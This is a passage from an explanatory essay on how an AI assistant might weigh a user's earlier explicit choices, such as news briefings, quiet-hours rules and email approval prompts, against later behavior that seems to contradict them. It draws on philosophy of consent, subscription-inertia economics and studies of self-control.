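# When a User's Earlier Explicit Choice and Later Behavior Disagree

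## What exactly is in conflict?

AI assistants increasingly do work that users arranged in advance. People ask for a news summary every morning, set rules about when messages may reach them, or give an assistant permission to send email. The assistant keeps acting on these decisions for weeks or months, even as the user's habits change. Suppose a user asked in the spring for a daily news briefing and read it most mornings, but has not opened one for five weeks. They have not cancelled it, so it still arrives every day. The assistant could keep sending it, stop, or ask. The right choice depends largely on why the user stopped reading, which the assistant does not know.

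The request for the briefing is a *standing choice*, an explicit earlier decision that the user meant to keep governing what the assistant does. Subscriptions, rules and permissions are all standing choices. The unopened briefings are a *behavioral signal*, something a user does or fails to do that suggests what they want without stating it. *Arbitration* is deciding what to do when a standing choice and a behavioral signal conflict.

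Two other cases will come up again. One user set the rule "no work messages after 9 p.m." and is now asking for the work messages at 10:30 p.m. Another set the rule "ask me before sending email" and has approved every email since.

Economists already have terms for part of this conflict. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, and a *revealed preference* is what an observer infers they want from their actions. That inference depends on an assumption about why the person acted. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of assistants that adapt to individual users, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between explicit preferences, which users specify, and implicit ones, which a system infers from behavior. They note that explicit signals are often highly informative but sparse, so developers frequently fall back on implicit ones. In the briefing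 example, the user asked for the briefing once and has since left it unopened thirty-five times, so a system that only counts signals will follow the behavior, whatever the reason for it.

The standing choice can mislead too. Through *inertia* (inattention or the trouble of changing things), people keep arrangements such as unused subscriptions whether or not they still want them. The fact that the user has not cancelled the briefing is therefore weak evidence that they want it.

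### Evidence and authority

A user's standing choice is evidence of what they want, but it also authorizes or forbids what the assistant does. For example, one of the controls in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) bars AI agents from running in the background unless the user has affirmatively chosen it. Under that control, an accurate prediction that the user would enjoy a background agent is not enough to justify turning one on.

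Philosophers of consent explain why the second role matters. *Consent* is an act that permits something otherwise impermissible, and a person can normally withdraw it. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger imagines a world without consent, in which surgery is permissible only if the patient really wants it. Arnold asks Beth to operate. His assurances make it more likely that he wants the operation, but people misjudge their own desires, and if he is wrong, Beth will have seriously wronged him by operating, so she might reasonably refuse. Consent, unlike more evidence about what Arnold wants, transfers that risk to him, so Beth does not violate his rights even if he has misread his own wishes.

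Philosophers disagree about whether a mere request has any such force. Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, argues that it does not. On this "epistemic account", asking for the salt gives a listener a reason to pass it only by informing them that the speaker wants it, and they would have the same reason if they learned this another way. Suppose someone pays a friend five dollars to ask Val for a book. If Val knows about the deal, Val has no reason to hand the book over. Weltman concedes that "almost nobody likes the epistemic account". Enoch (2011), in *Giving Practical Reasons*, starts from the opposite intuition, that a colleague has no reason to read his mediocre draft until he asks, and that his asking creates one.

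On the epistemic account, the user's request for the briefing matters only as information about what the user wants, so good enough evidence of lost interest replaces it entirely. If the request instead created a reason of its own, fading interest does not automatically cancel it, and the assistant owes the user something more, perhaps a question. The epistemic account is most plausible for small favors like passing the salt. It is much less plausible for permission to read a mailbox or spend money, where people care who decided as well as whether the assistant guessed right.

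Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, contrasts two views of whether behavior can itself give or remove authority. On the Mental View, consent is entirely a matter of the person's will, and behavior at most signals it. On the Behavioral View, which he defends, nobody gives up a right without some outward behavior. In his example, Harriet leaves a scarf at Ian's party, ignores his message about it, privately decides to let it go, and later changes her mind. Dougherty thinks the scarf is still hers because she had not yet shown her decision. But if she had left it unclaimed for so long that she could reasonably have been expected to claim it by then, that omission would itself have indicated abandonment.

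Five weeks of unopened briefings look much like the unclaimed scarf. The comparison has limits, since Dougherty also holds that failing to protest is too ambiguous to count as consent to sex, and he warns against applying conclusions about property to the body. Still, there is at least a case for letting long silence end an arrangement but not grant a permission the user never gave.

Bolinger is more willing to let behavior create permissions, even unintended ones, but only if people in the community generally know that the behavior communicates consent and can avoid it without undue difficulty. Saying "feel free to borrow my car" easily meets both conditions. Approving every email meets neither, because people don't generally understand twenty approvals to mean "stop asking me", and the user could avoid sending that message only by refusing emails they want sent. Leaving a briefing unopened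 is easier to avoid, since opening one takes a tap, and a provider could meet the first condition by clearly announcing that unread briefings will stop.

She adds that when mistakes would be costly and fall mostly on the other person, and asking is easy, relying on a weaker signal is impermissible. Even a well-founded belief that someone consented doesn't mean they did. Suppose a nurse gives a doctor a consent form signed in the patient's name and reports having watched the patient sign it, but there was a mix-up and the patient never signed or agreed to anything. The doctor may be blameless for operating, but has still wronged the patient. This matters for systems like the one in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), which predicts a user's permission decisions partly from the preferences of similar users. Even if such a system correctly predicted nearly every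 time what a user would allow, whether the user had allowed it would remain an open question.

### Not using, breaking and waiving

The three running cases involve different kinds of behavior, and it would be a mistake to score them on one scale of "engagement".

The briefing user is *not using* something, which has many possible causes. They may be on holiday or too busy with work, they may get all they need from the headline in the notification, or they may have lost interest.

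The user who asks for work messages at half past ten is *acting against a rule*. The request is also an explicit instruction, so two decisions by the same person compete, and both have some claim to authority. How to weigh them depends largely on why the user set the rule. If it was a *self-binding choice*, meant to restrain the user's own later behavior, then tonight's request is exactly what the user anticipated. If the rule only reflected a quiet period at work, the request may be a sensible exception or a change of mind. Either way, handing over tonight's messages does not require the assistant to drop the rule for tomorrow.

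The email user is *routinely waiving a safeguard*. Strictly speaking, they haven't contradicted themselves, because they asked for a chance to decide, got it, and said yes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied this pattern with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The 35 who wrote standing rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then proposed actions beyond the assigned task, they approved 133 of the 199 requests that reached them.

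The individual actions suggest that "allow" would not have served these people as well as "ask". All 31 participants who got the question let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 15 of 31 let it post publicly that they were traveling. An assistant that had generalized from the phone call would have made the post for the 16 people who refused it. Yan describes a gap between preference and commitment, since choosing "ask" leaves each case undecided until it comes up. The simulation involved no real money or messages, so people may have approved more freely than they would in real life.

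Approvals may not even show that the user wanted the particular action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, which suggests that many approve the prompts by reflex. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which it had replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The company was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result, but that interest does not easily explain the drop over a session. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that the user trusts the assistant to send email alone, but the email rule may also be giving them little protection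 by now.

Some users want to be asked for approval less often. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user who approves every update to a set of Notion pages complains about the repeated prompts. The user asks for a new setting that is "opt-in, visible, and revocable" and keeps confirmation for destructive actions. This would let the user make a new standing choice, so ChatGPT would not have to guess whether the old one still applied. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes such controls. An approval prompt may offer "Allow once" or, for some accounts and actions, "Always allow", and the user has to pick the wider option. Some actions, including sending email and making purchases, may need extra review.

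A middle course is to extend an earlier approval to new cases, but only within limits. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), extends approval to a new action when it falls within an existing boundary. In a small user study, it let 41.9% of the agent's actions through without another prompt.

### Two ways of getting it wrong

An assistant makes a *wrongful stop* when it ends or overrides a standing choice that the user still wants, and a *wrongful persistence* when it acts on one that the user no longer wants. "Stop" refers to the choice, not the assistant's activity, so wrongly stopping "ask me before sending email" means that the assistant sends more email.

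| Standing choice | Cost of a wrongful stop | Cost of a wrongful persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily news briefing | A missed morning's news, until the user asks again | One more unread item a day |
| "No work messages after 9 p.m." | Work returns to evenings the user wanted to protect | The user waits for messages they now want |
| "Ask me before sending email" | An email goes out that the user would have refused | Another prompt to tap |
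| Recurring payment for insurance | Cover lapses, perhaps unnoticed until a claim | Money leaves the account every month |
| Reminder to take medicine | Missed doses | A needless notification |

For the briefing, both errors do little harm and are easy to undo, so a rough guess is enough. Errors with payments can be more serious, and which one is worse depends on what the money buys. Continuing to pay for a forgotten streaming service wastes a few dollars a month, while cancelling insurance could be ruinous. With the medical reminder, nearly all the harm comes from wrongly stopping it. Behavior is also a less reliable signal there, because someone who sees the notification and takes the tablet has no reason to open anything. People set reminders because they expect to forget, so they are badly placed to notice when one stops coming.

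Persistence is most harmful when the assistant's actions cannot be undone. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) rejects treating consent to agents as static, and gives the example of an agent that continues as though consent still held when other parties may already have stored the user's data. Asking the user to decide again, or *reconfirmation*, can prevent either error, but it takes some of the user's attention. Legal rules on consent sometimes limit the assistant's choices.

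### What ChatGPT already does

Providers already arbitrate such conflicts, at least in simple ways. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains how a user can ask for work that runs once, repeats on a schedule, watches for a change, or starts when something happens in a connected app such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends running the job once in a chat, correcting the result, and then telling ChatGPT when to repeat it. The Scheduled page lists completed runs and upcoming tasks, and the user can edit, pause or delete them there. Free accounts can have three active tasks, and the largest plans can have fifteen.

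The help page also warns, "Inactive tasks may pause automatically." OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) said in June that unattended tasks may pause after a period of inactivity. Neither statement specifies how long the period is, or whether leaving results unread counts as inactivity. If it does, the briefing user's five weeks of silence could be enough to pause the briefing. A pause is mild because the user can resume the task, and there are practical reasons for it, since a task can use up the user's allowance even when it posts no update. But the warning is not limited to news briefings, and OpenAI offers the same feature for reminders.

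Silence has a different effect when a task needs permission. OpenAI's scheduled tasks pause at actions that require approval, which may include sending a message, until the user reviews the action. Not responding can therefore delay a task, but it doesn't approve the email.

Some recurring tasks begin without the user choosing them. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT may create a "Weekly finances update" that the user never requested, leaving it to the user to pause or delete it. Ignoring that update doesn't contradict an earlier request, as ignoring a requested briefing might. OpenAI has also moved from automatic updates to requested ones. Its Pulse feature prepared daily updates overnight from a user's past chats, saved memories and feedback. OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Pulse* that it was retiring the feature and told people who wanted to keep getting updates to ask for a daily briefing.

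## What does it show when people stop using what they signed up for?

The user with the unread news briefing doesn't open it but hasn't cancelled it either. The unopened briefings suggest that they no longer want it, even though keeping the subscription suggests that they do. Economists have good evidence that not cancelling is only a weak sign that someone still wants a subscription, because they have studied what happens when paying customers have to decide again whether to keep one.

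### When the payment card changes

An automatically renewing subscription continues until the customer cancels it. But when the customer's payment card expires or goes missing, the seller usually needs the new card's details, and the subscription ends if the customer doesn't provide them. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used these moments to test whether people still wanted what they were paying for.

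The researchers used transactions from a large US payment card network between 2017 and 2021. They chose ten services, including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers, each with at least half a million monthly subscribers in the data. Their agreement with the network prevented them from naming the services. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years, all on cards that changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

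In an ordinary month, about 2% of the original subscribers dropped out. Around a card replacement, about 8% dropped out each month for two months. The jump appeared at all ten services, and it was about as large after 18 months as after six. Spending on gas and groceries returned to its old level on the new cards, so customers had not simply moved their spending to another card.

Einav and colleagues built two models to measure inertia from the jump. In the attention model, *v* is what the service is worth to a subscriber in a given month, minus its price. It starts above zero, because otherwise the subscriber would not have signed up. Each later month's *v* is the previous month's multiplied by a persistence factor, plus a random shock. A fully attentive subscriber would cancel as soon as *v* fell below zero. But in an ordinary month, a subscriber reconsiders only with probability λ, and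 otherwise the subscription renews whatever *v* is. When the card changes, λ is 1, because the subscriber has to enter the new details.

The estimates of λ averaged 0.18 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.50. At 0.18, a subscriber makes a real decision about once every five or six months. At the service with the lowest λ, a subscriber makes one closer to once every two years. That service lost more than 30% of its subscribers when their cards changed.

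In the switching-cost model, subscribers pay attention every month, but acting takes effort, valued at κ. Cancelling in an ordinary month takes this effort, so people stay as long as *v* is above −κ. When the card changes, staying takes the effort instead, so they remain only if *v* is above κ. The model fits the data only if κ is large. At the median service, κ was 0.8 times the surplus that new subscribers typically got, and at three services it was at least three times as large.

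The card data cannot separate the two causes, because a new card both draws attention to the subscription and makes leaving effortless. Either inattention (a low λ) or the trouble of cancelling (a high κ) can reproduce the sharp drop, and the services with the lowest λ in one model tend to have the highest κ in the other. Separating them would take something like a reminder that attracts attention without making cancelling any easier. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the stronger force, partly because nearly 90% of consumers in one survey underestimated their spending on subscriptions. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the paper, Strulov-Shlain points out that the two may also be linked, since the effort of acting can be part of why people don't act.

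Inertia is worth a lot to sellers under either model. Einav and colleagues simulated ten years of renewals and found that inertia raised revenue by an average of 87% in the attention model and 120% in the switching-cost model. In the attention model, the increase ranged from 14% at one service to 230% at another, where people stayed for an average of 14.2 months but would have left after 3.9 if they had been attentive. Making subscribers choose again every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue in either model. The simulations assume that prices and the people who sign up stay the same.

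So a customer who is still paying may well not want the service, and the likelihood varies greatly between services. An assistant's free briefing could fall anywhere in that range. It has no monthly charge to prompt the user to reconsider, but it does send a notification every morning.

In the switching-cost model, though, some of the people who dropped out when their card changed still wanted the service. They valued it at slightly more than its price, but not by enough to justify typing in a card number. An assistant that asked "Do you still want this briefing?" and treated no reply as a no would similarly lose users who still wanted the briefing, but not enough to answer.

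Einav and colleagues found that about 20% of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more returned to the service within the 25 months they observed. Stopping payment is different from not using something, and the count misses anyone who returned with a card on another account. Even so, if one in five people who stop paying later return, five weeks of unopened briefings can hardly show that a user no longer wants the news.

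### People who expect to forget

The card data covers only people who had already subscribed. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, started with people who were still deciding whether to sign up. In the summer of 2018, a large European newspaper showed randomly chosen trial offers to readers who reached its paywall. The researchers analyzed about 1.4 million of these readers and followed their subscriptions until April 2020.

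Some trial offers became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled. Others ended automatically unless the reader chose to continue. The trials also varied in length (two or four weeks) and price (nothing or €0.99). After the trial, the price was the same for everyone, at €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99. To cancel, a subscriber had to phone, write, email or use the website's contact page.

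During the trial period, 35% fewer readers subscribed when the offer renewed automatically than when it did not. The two kinds of offer should have been equally popular if readers had given no thought to their own forgetfulness or had trusted themselves to cancel in time. The researchers roughly estimate that automatic renewal put off as many people as adding about €4 to the trial price would have.

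Inertia then helped the newspaper for a while. Readers with the auto-renewing offer spent more days subscribed for several months after the trial, 20% to 38% more in the early months. The gap then closed, and after about a year it reversed. Over the whole period, 23% fewer of these readers ever subscribed. The newspaper earned more from them at first, but by month 16 the difference in total revenue was no longer statistically significant.

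Miller and colleagues estimate that a subscriber who would rather cancel has an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month. At that rate, 38 out of 100 such subscribers would still be paying six months later. The 85% estimate is close to the average in the card data, where 82% of subscribers don't reconsider in a given month, although the two teams measured inertia in quite different ways.

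Most people seem to expect this. The researchers' main model classes about 46% of readers as inert, and only 8% of those as unaware of it. The researchers can distinguish the two groups by how they respond to the offer. An unaware reader accepts an auto-renewing trial as readily as one that doesn't renew automatically, and then fails to cancel. A reader who knows their own habits accepts it only if the trial is worth the risk of paying for longer than they want. The researchers can therefore use the missing sign-ups to estimate how many people are aware, and the slow cancellations to estimate how inert they are. The model allows only full awareness or none, so the exact split is less certain than the finding that many readers avoided the auto-renewing trial.

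Some readers may also have resented the offer. Fewer people in the auto-renewing group became long-term subscribers, even though both groups could choose the same contracts after the trial. Miller and colleagues call this "spite", but they estimate it was worth only about three cents a month.

Existing subscribers make people seem worse at predicting their own behavior than they are. In the model, inert readers who don't expect to forget make up about 4% of all readers, but up to 20% of auto-renewing subscribers in the first months at full price. Readers who knew they would forget had often declined the offer. Similarly, an assistant provider that studied only its dormant tasks could wrongly conclude that users rarely think ahead.

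When they set up a briefing, many users could probably say what should happen if they stop reading it. The experiment suggests that some would be more willing to start one if they knew it would end by itself. Strulov-Shlain proposes something similar for paid services, a subscription that refunds part of the price for any period when the customer doesn't use it.

### How little they read

Einav and colleagues had data on payments but not on use. Miller and colleagues had both, because the newspaper recorded visits to its website. They looked at people who had taken the two-week trial for €0.99 and compared their reading in the two weeks after the trial ended.

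| Trial offer | After the trial | People | Visited the site at all | Average pages viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed automatically | Still subscribed | 85 | 49% | 24 |
| Renewed automatically | Not subscribed | 97 | 37% | 10 |
| Ended automatically | Subscribed | 75 | 91% | 63 |
| Ended automatically | Not subscribed | 400 | 49% | 12 |

Half of the people whose subscriptions had renewed automatically did not visit the site once. As a group, automatic renewers were no more likely to visit than people who had let the trial lapse, who could still read the free articles. Among those who had actively chosen to subscribe after the trial, 91% visited. So in this setting, not using a subscription was associated with not wanting it.

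But not visiting was not a reliable sign for any one person. About 9% of the people who had just chosen to pay did not visit in those two weeks either. Subscribers whose trials had renewed automatically viewed twice as many pages on average as people who had let theirs lapse, so some of them were evidently getting some value from the subscription. The groups are small, two weeks is a short time, and the newspaper's tracking could miss visits from another device.

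The automatically renewed subscribers were more than five times as likely to go two weeks without a visit as those who had chosen to subscribe. But to estimate the probability that a particular user has lost interest, we would also need to know how common lost interest was among users overall.

### Useful without being opened

People sign up for some services that they expect to need only rarely. Many people in Japan have an earthquake and tsunami notification service from NHK, the public broadcaster, on their phones, according to the Reuters Institute's *Walking the notification tightrope* (2025). If someone has not opened it for a year, perhaps there was no earthquake near them. The same applies when a user asks an assistant to alert them if a flight is cancelled or their bank balance falls below a limit. Until that happens, a user who wants the alert behaves the same way as one who has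 forgotten it, so their silence is not evidence either way. If a user is at home during three flood warnings and swipes each one away, the assistant has more evidence about whether they still want the warnings.

People can dismiss a false alert and still want the service. *Seizure Forecasting* surveyed people with epilepsy and their caregivers about a hypothetical device that predicts seizures. After a false warning, 65% said they would probably keep using it, compared with 52% after a seizure that the device had rated unlikely. People may act differently with a real device, but these answers fit the purpose of a warning service, which is to avoid missing the rare event.

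People can also value access itself. *Paying too much and being happy about it* (Lambrecht and Skiera, 2006) reports that many users prefer a flat rate even when paying per use would cost them less. One explanation is that a fixed price protects them from a high bill in a month of heavy use. So someone who barely uses a flat-rate service this month may still be paying for what they wanted.

A person may use a news service every day without opening anything. The Reuters Institute's *News Alerts and the Battle for Lockscreen* surveyed smartphone users in Taiwan, the United States, Britain and Germany in 2016. Of those who received news alerts, 72% said they valued them, but only 44% said they tapped on them for more information. One man in Taiwan said he would ideally get 80% of the information from the notification alone. Most interviewees preferred getting slightly too many alerts to missing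 something. If the briefing's notification includes the main headlines, the user who stopped opening the briefing five weeks ago may still be reading as much of it as they want.

People do turn off alerts they no longer want. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of eight countries, 43% of those who got no news alerts said they had actively disabled them. Switching off an alert is usually easier than phoning or writing to a newspaper to cancel, so leaving one on is somewhat better evidence that the person wants it. It is still not strong evidence, because in 2016 a substantial minority of users did not know how to find or change their alert settings.

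### Errors in counting opens

Sometimes the record of what a person opened is wrong. Email senders usually detect an open by putting an invisible image in the message and recording when the recipient's mail program fetches it.

If a mail program blocks images, someone can read an entire email without the software recording it as opened. *Utilization of marketing automation tools for delivery of a faculty development curriculum* describes a program that sent 11,560 teaching emails to 120 physicians. The software counted 39.4% of them as opened. The researchers thought the true share was probably higher, because not loading images fully was a common option in the physicians' email program. *Promoting Engagement With a Digital Health Intervention (HeLP-Diabetes)* warns of the same undercount.

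Apple's mail program can cause the opposite error. Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* explains that, by default, the program fetches a message's remote content even if the user never opens the message. The sender can therefore log an open for a message that nobody has looked at. *Engagement with health research summaries via digital communication to All of Us* reports that opens became less reliable when Apple introduced this behavior in September 2021, so the team at All of Us, a US health research program, began relying on clicks. But clicks also miss people, because the emails contained short, simply written summaries that many participants probably read without needing to click.

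If the briefing arrives by email, these errors could mislead an assistant in either direction. A user of Apple's mail program might appear to open every briefing without reading any, and a user who blocks images might appear to ignore briefings they read every day. Collecting more days of data would not help, because the same setting produces the same error every morning. If thirty-five missing opens all have the same cause, such as blocked images or a long holiday, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty-five.

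An assistant can rule out some of these explanations. The briefing user's opens registered normally until five weeks ago, so blocked images are an unlikely cause unless the user has changed phones or settings. If the user has talked to the assistant every day and skipped only the briefing, they are probably not on holiday. If they have not used the assistant at all, the unread briefings add almost no information beyond their absence.

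### Silence and consent

The unopened briefings are stronger evidence of what the user wants than the fact that they haven't cancelled, provided that the assistant has measured opens correctly and the notification alone doesn't give the user what they need. Whether the user still consents is a separate question that depends on what they agreed to at the start.

In the newspaper experiment, many readers in both groups did nothing when the trial ended. This led to a charge of €19.99 under one contract and ended the subscription under the other, and chance had decided which contract each reader was offered. The earlier agreement that silence would mean "continue" gave the newspaper permission to charge some of them. They had probably understood that term. When the researchers showed examples of the offers to 101 people, 98 could correctly tell which ones renewed automatically.

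A subscriber's original agreement can remain in force after they stop wanting the service. But a subscriber who never thinks about the subscription isn't deciding to keep it, so a year of inattention gives the seller no more authority than it had on the first day. The law may require more of the seller, such as reminders or an easy way to cancel.

Non-use does not withdraw consent either, unless the provider has made clear that unread briefings will stop. The newspaper's readers responded well to a trial that ended automatically, so some users might welcome such a term. But it would be unfair if the provider measured reading inaccurately. For example, if the provider counted email opens, a reader who blocks images would lose a briefing they read every day.

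An assistant also doesn't need to show that consent has lapsed before it stops doing something, because permission to send a briefing or read a calendar does not by itself oblige it to do so. Removing an unused permission, as Chrome does for websites that people no longer visit, is therefore easier to justify than dropping a medicine reminder that the user is relying on the assistant to send.

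## When someone breaks their own rule, have they changed their mind?

When the user with the rule "no work messages after 9 p.m." asks for their work messages at 10:30, the request has at least four possible explanations.

The user may have changed their mind, perhaps because a new job has different hours. They may be giving in to temptation, which they made the rule to prevent. Tonight may be an exception, because a colleague is dealing with an urgent fault and needs an answer. Or the rule may be badly worded. Someone who wrote it to stop notifications from interrupting dinner may never have meant to stop themselves from looking.

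| Explanation | On reflection, does the user want the messages tonight? | Do they want the rule tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed mind | Yes | No |
| Temptation | No | Yes |
| Exception for tonight | Yes | Yes |
| Badly worded rule | Yes | Yes, with better wording |

Of the four explanations, a change of mind is the only reason to drop the rule. Temptation is the only reason to hold back tonight's messages, and it is the hardest to recognize because someone who is tempted can make exactly the same request as someone who has changed their mind.

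### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) showed how temptation can mislead a company that infers what people want from what they do. They compare an online platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

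In their model, a user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos, and two "selves" share control over when to stop. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. The reflective self thinks ahead. Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
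- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v̄* − *W* from each item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs the user *W*, because they get nothing from it and lose the time. Adding the phases together gives:

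Items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Welfare per visit = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected welfare is negative.

Suppose *v̄* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.75, and the platform makes its content more and more tempting without making it better.

| *p* (how tempting the content is) | Average items per visit | Average welfare per visit |
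|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.875 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement almost triples while welfare falls from 8 to 1, and then the user quits. A platform that tracked only engagement would see steady improvement until the user went "cold turkey", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it. They prove that when only *p* changes, the value of *p* that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. In this example, that happens at twelve items per visit.

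Tempting content can still be good for the user. If the change that raised *p* from 0 to 0.5 also raised the average value of an item from 3 to 3.5, welfare would rise from 8 to 9.

A platform can't always sort this out by collecting more data. Consider two users who both have a *v̄* of 3 and a *W* of 1. For the first, *q* is 0.75 and *p* is 0.5; for the second, those values are swapped. Both look at five items per visit on average, but the first user wanted four of them and gets a welfare of 7, while the second wanted only two and gets 1. The two phases of a visit follow the same kind of probability distribution, so swapping *p* and *q* leaves the whole pattern of long and short visits unchanged, not just the average. Even a million recorded visits would not reveal which user was which.

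Counting late requests for work messages has the same problem. Thirty requests in two months make a one-night exception unlikely, but the count can't distinguish a change of mind from a persistent temptation, because either would produce that many.

### Evidence that people want limits

The model shows that temptation could mislead an observer, but not how common temptation is. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured it in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. Participants installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, this time averaged 153 minutes a day.

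A randomly chosen group could also use Phone Dashboard to set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When a participant reached a limit, the app closed. Depending on their version of Phone Dashboard, they could then give themselves more time immediately, after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

Although the researchers offered no reward for setting limits, 89% of the group set limits strict enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. Over twelve weeks, the group spent 22 minutes (16%) less per day on the six apps than people without the feature. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which someone who wanted only to follow the impulse of the moment would have no reason to do.

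Many of these people also kept breaking their limits. If strictly applied, the limits would have cut their earlier phone use by 53 minutes a day. Actual use fell by less than half that, mainly because participants gave themselves extra time. Yet only about 4% permanently opted out of limits. Overriding a limit was therefore a poor sign that someone wanted to remove it, which is a good reason not to treat one late request as the end of the rule about work messages.

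In a separate part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. They take this as evidence of habit, meaning that using an app less now reduces how much people want to use it later.

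They then combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because each unwanted minute strengthens the habit and leads to more use later. The 31% is less certain than the measured effect of the limits because it depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade.

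There are other reasons for caution. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted. The researchers expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had less effect. Roughly half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone. Participants with limits reported less compulsive use, but the improvement in their overall well-being was too small to distinguish from zero.

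The effect also varied widely between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An assistant would misjudge many of its users if it always blamed temptation for a broken rule or never considered it.

### What could separate temptation from a change of mind?

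Temptation depends on the situation, whereas a real change of mind should also show when the user is calm. The hour of the request doesn't help distinguish the two here, because nobody can break this rule before 9 p.m., but what the user does with the rule at other times is much more informative. A user who deletes it on a Sunday afternoon probably isn't acting on temptation. If they instead review their settings that afternoon and choose to keep the rule, after asking for messages on four evenings that week, they probably haven't changed their mind. Simply leaving the rule in place is weaker evidence, since inertia would produce the same result.

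The request itself may also help show whether the user is making an exception or has changed their mind. Someone dealing with an urgent fault is likely to ask for one colleague's message, and may well explain why. "Show me everything from work" is less likely to be an exception. A user who says "I only meant the notifications" has settled the question by explaining what the rule covered.

#### Waiting and effort

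A short wait can separate a passing impulse from a real need. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues explain that people deciding whether to use an app a few minutes from now don't face the same temptation as people who can open it immediately. Those who wait are therefore likely to choose something closer to what they want on reflection, and anyone who needs their messages can still get them.

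Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar suggestion about breaks. If a platform inserts a pause into its feed, a user who is still interested on reflection will probably continue, while one who was only "hooked" has a chance to leave. If many users leave at the first break, temptation was probably keeping them there. Comparing different kinds of content can also help. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more tempting.

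But a wait also deters people who want something only a little. Some subscribers in the payment-card study probably valued their subscription and still did not bother to enter a new card number. A user who gives up after two minutes may have been mildly curious rather than tempted. And a user who is anxious about work may wait twenty minutes, go ahead, and regret it later, so a wait can only rule out impulses that fade quickly. Allcott and colleagues describe the right amount of friction as an open question and are studying it by comparing the different delays in their experiment.

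#### Regret

The assistant could ask the next morning whether the user was glad to have seen the messages. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes a recommender system based on the difference between what people choose and how they rate it afterwards. In its model, each option has an "enrichment" value (what the user really wants from it) and a "temptation" value (its immediate appeal). Both affect choices and ratings, but enrichment counts for more in ratings because people reflect more when rating than when choosing.

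For example, suppose a thread of work messages scores 2 for enrichment and 9 for temptation, while a novel scores 6 and 3. A user who gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 when choosing will score the thread at 6.2 and the novel at 4.2, and read the thread. If the weight rises to 0.8 when they look back, the thread gets 3.4 and the novel 5.4. Someone who saw only the choice would conclude that the user preferred the work messages. The user's later rating adds the missing information because it weights the same two values differently.

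Anwar and colleagues tested their system on simulated data and a set of film ratings, and it did better than systems that ignored temptation. Regret about work messages would be harder to interpret. A user might regret reading them because they contained bad news, even though looking was sensible. They might also report regret because they think they ought to feel it.

#### Learning from past choices

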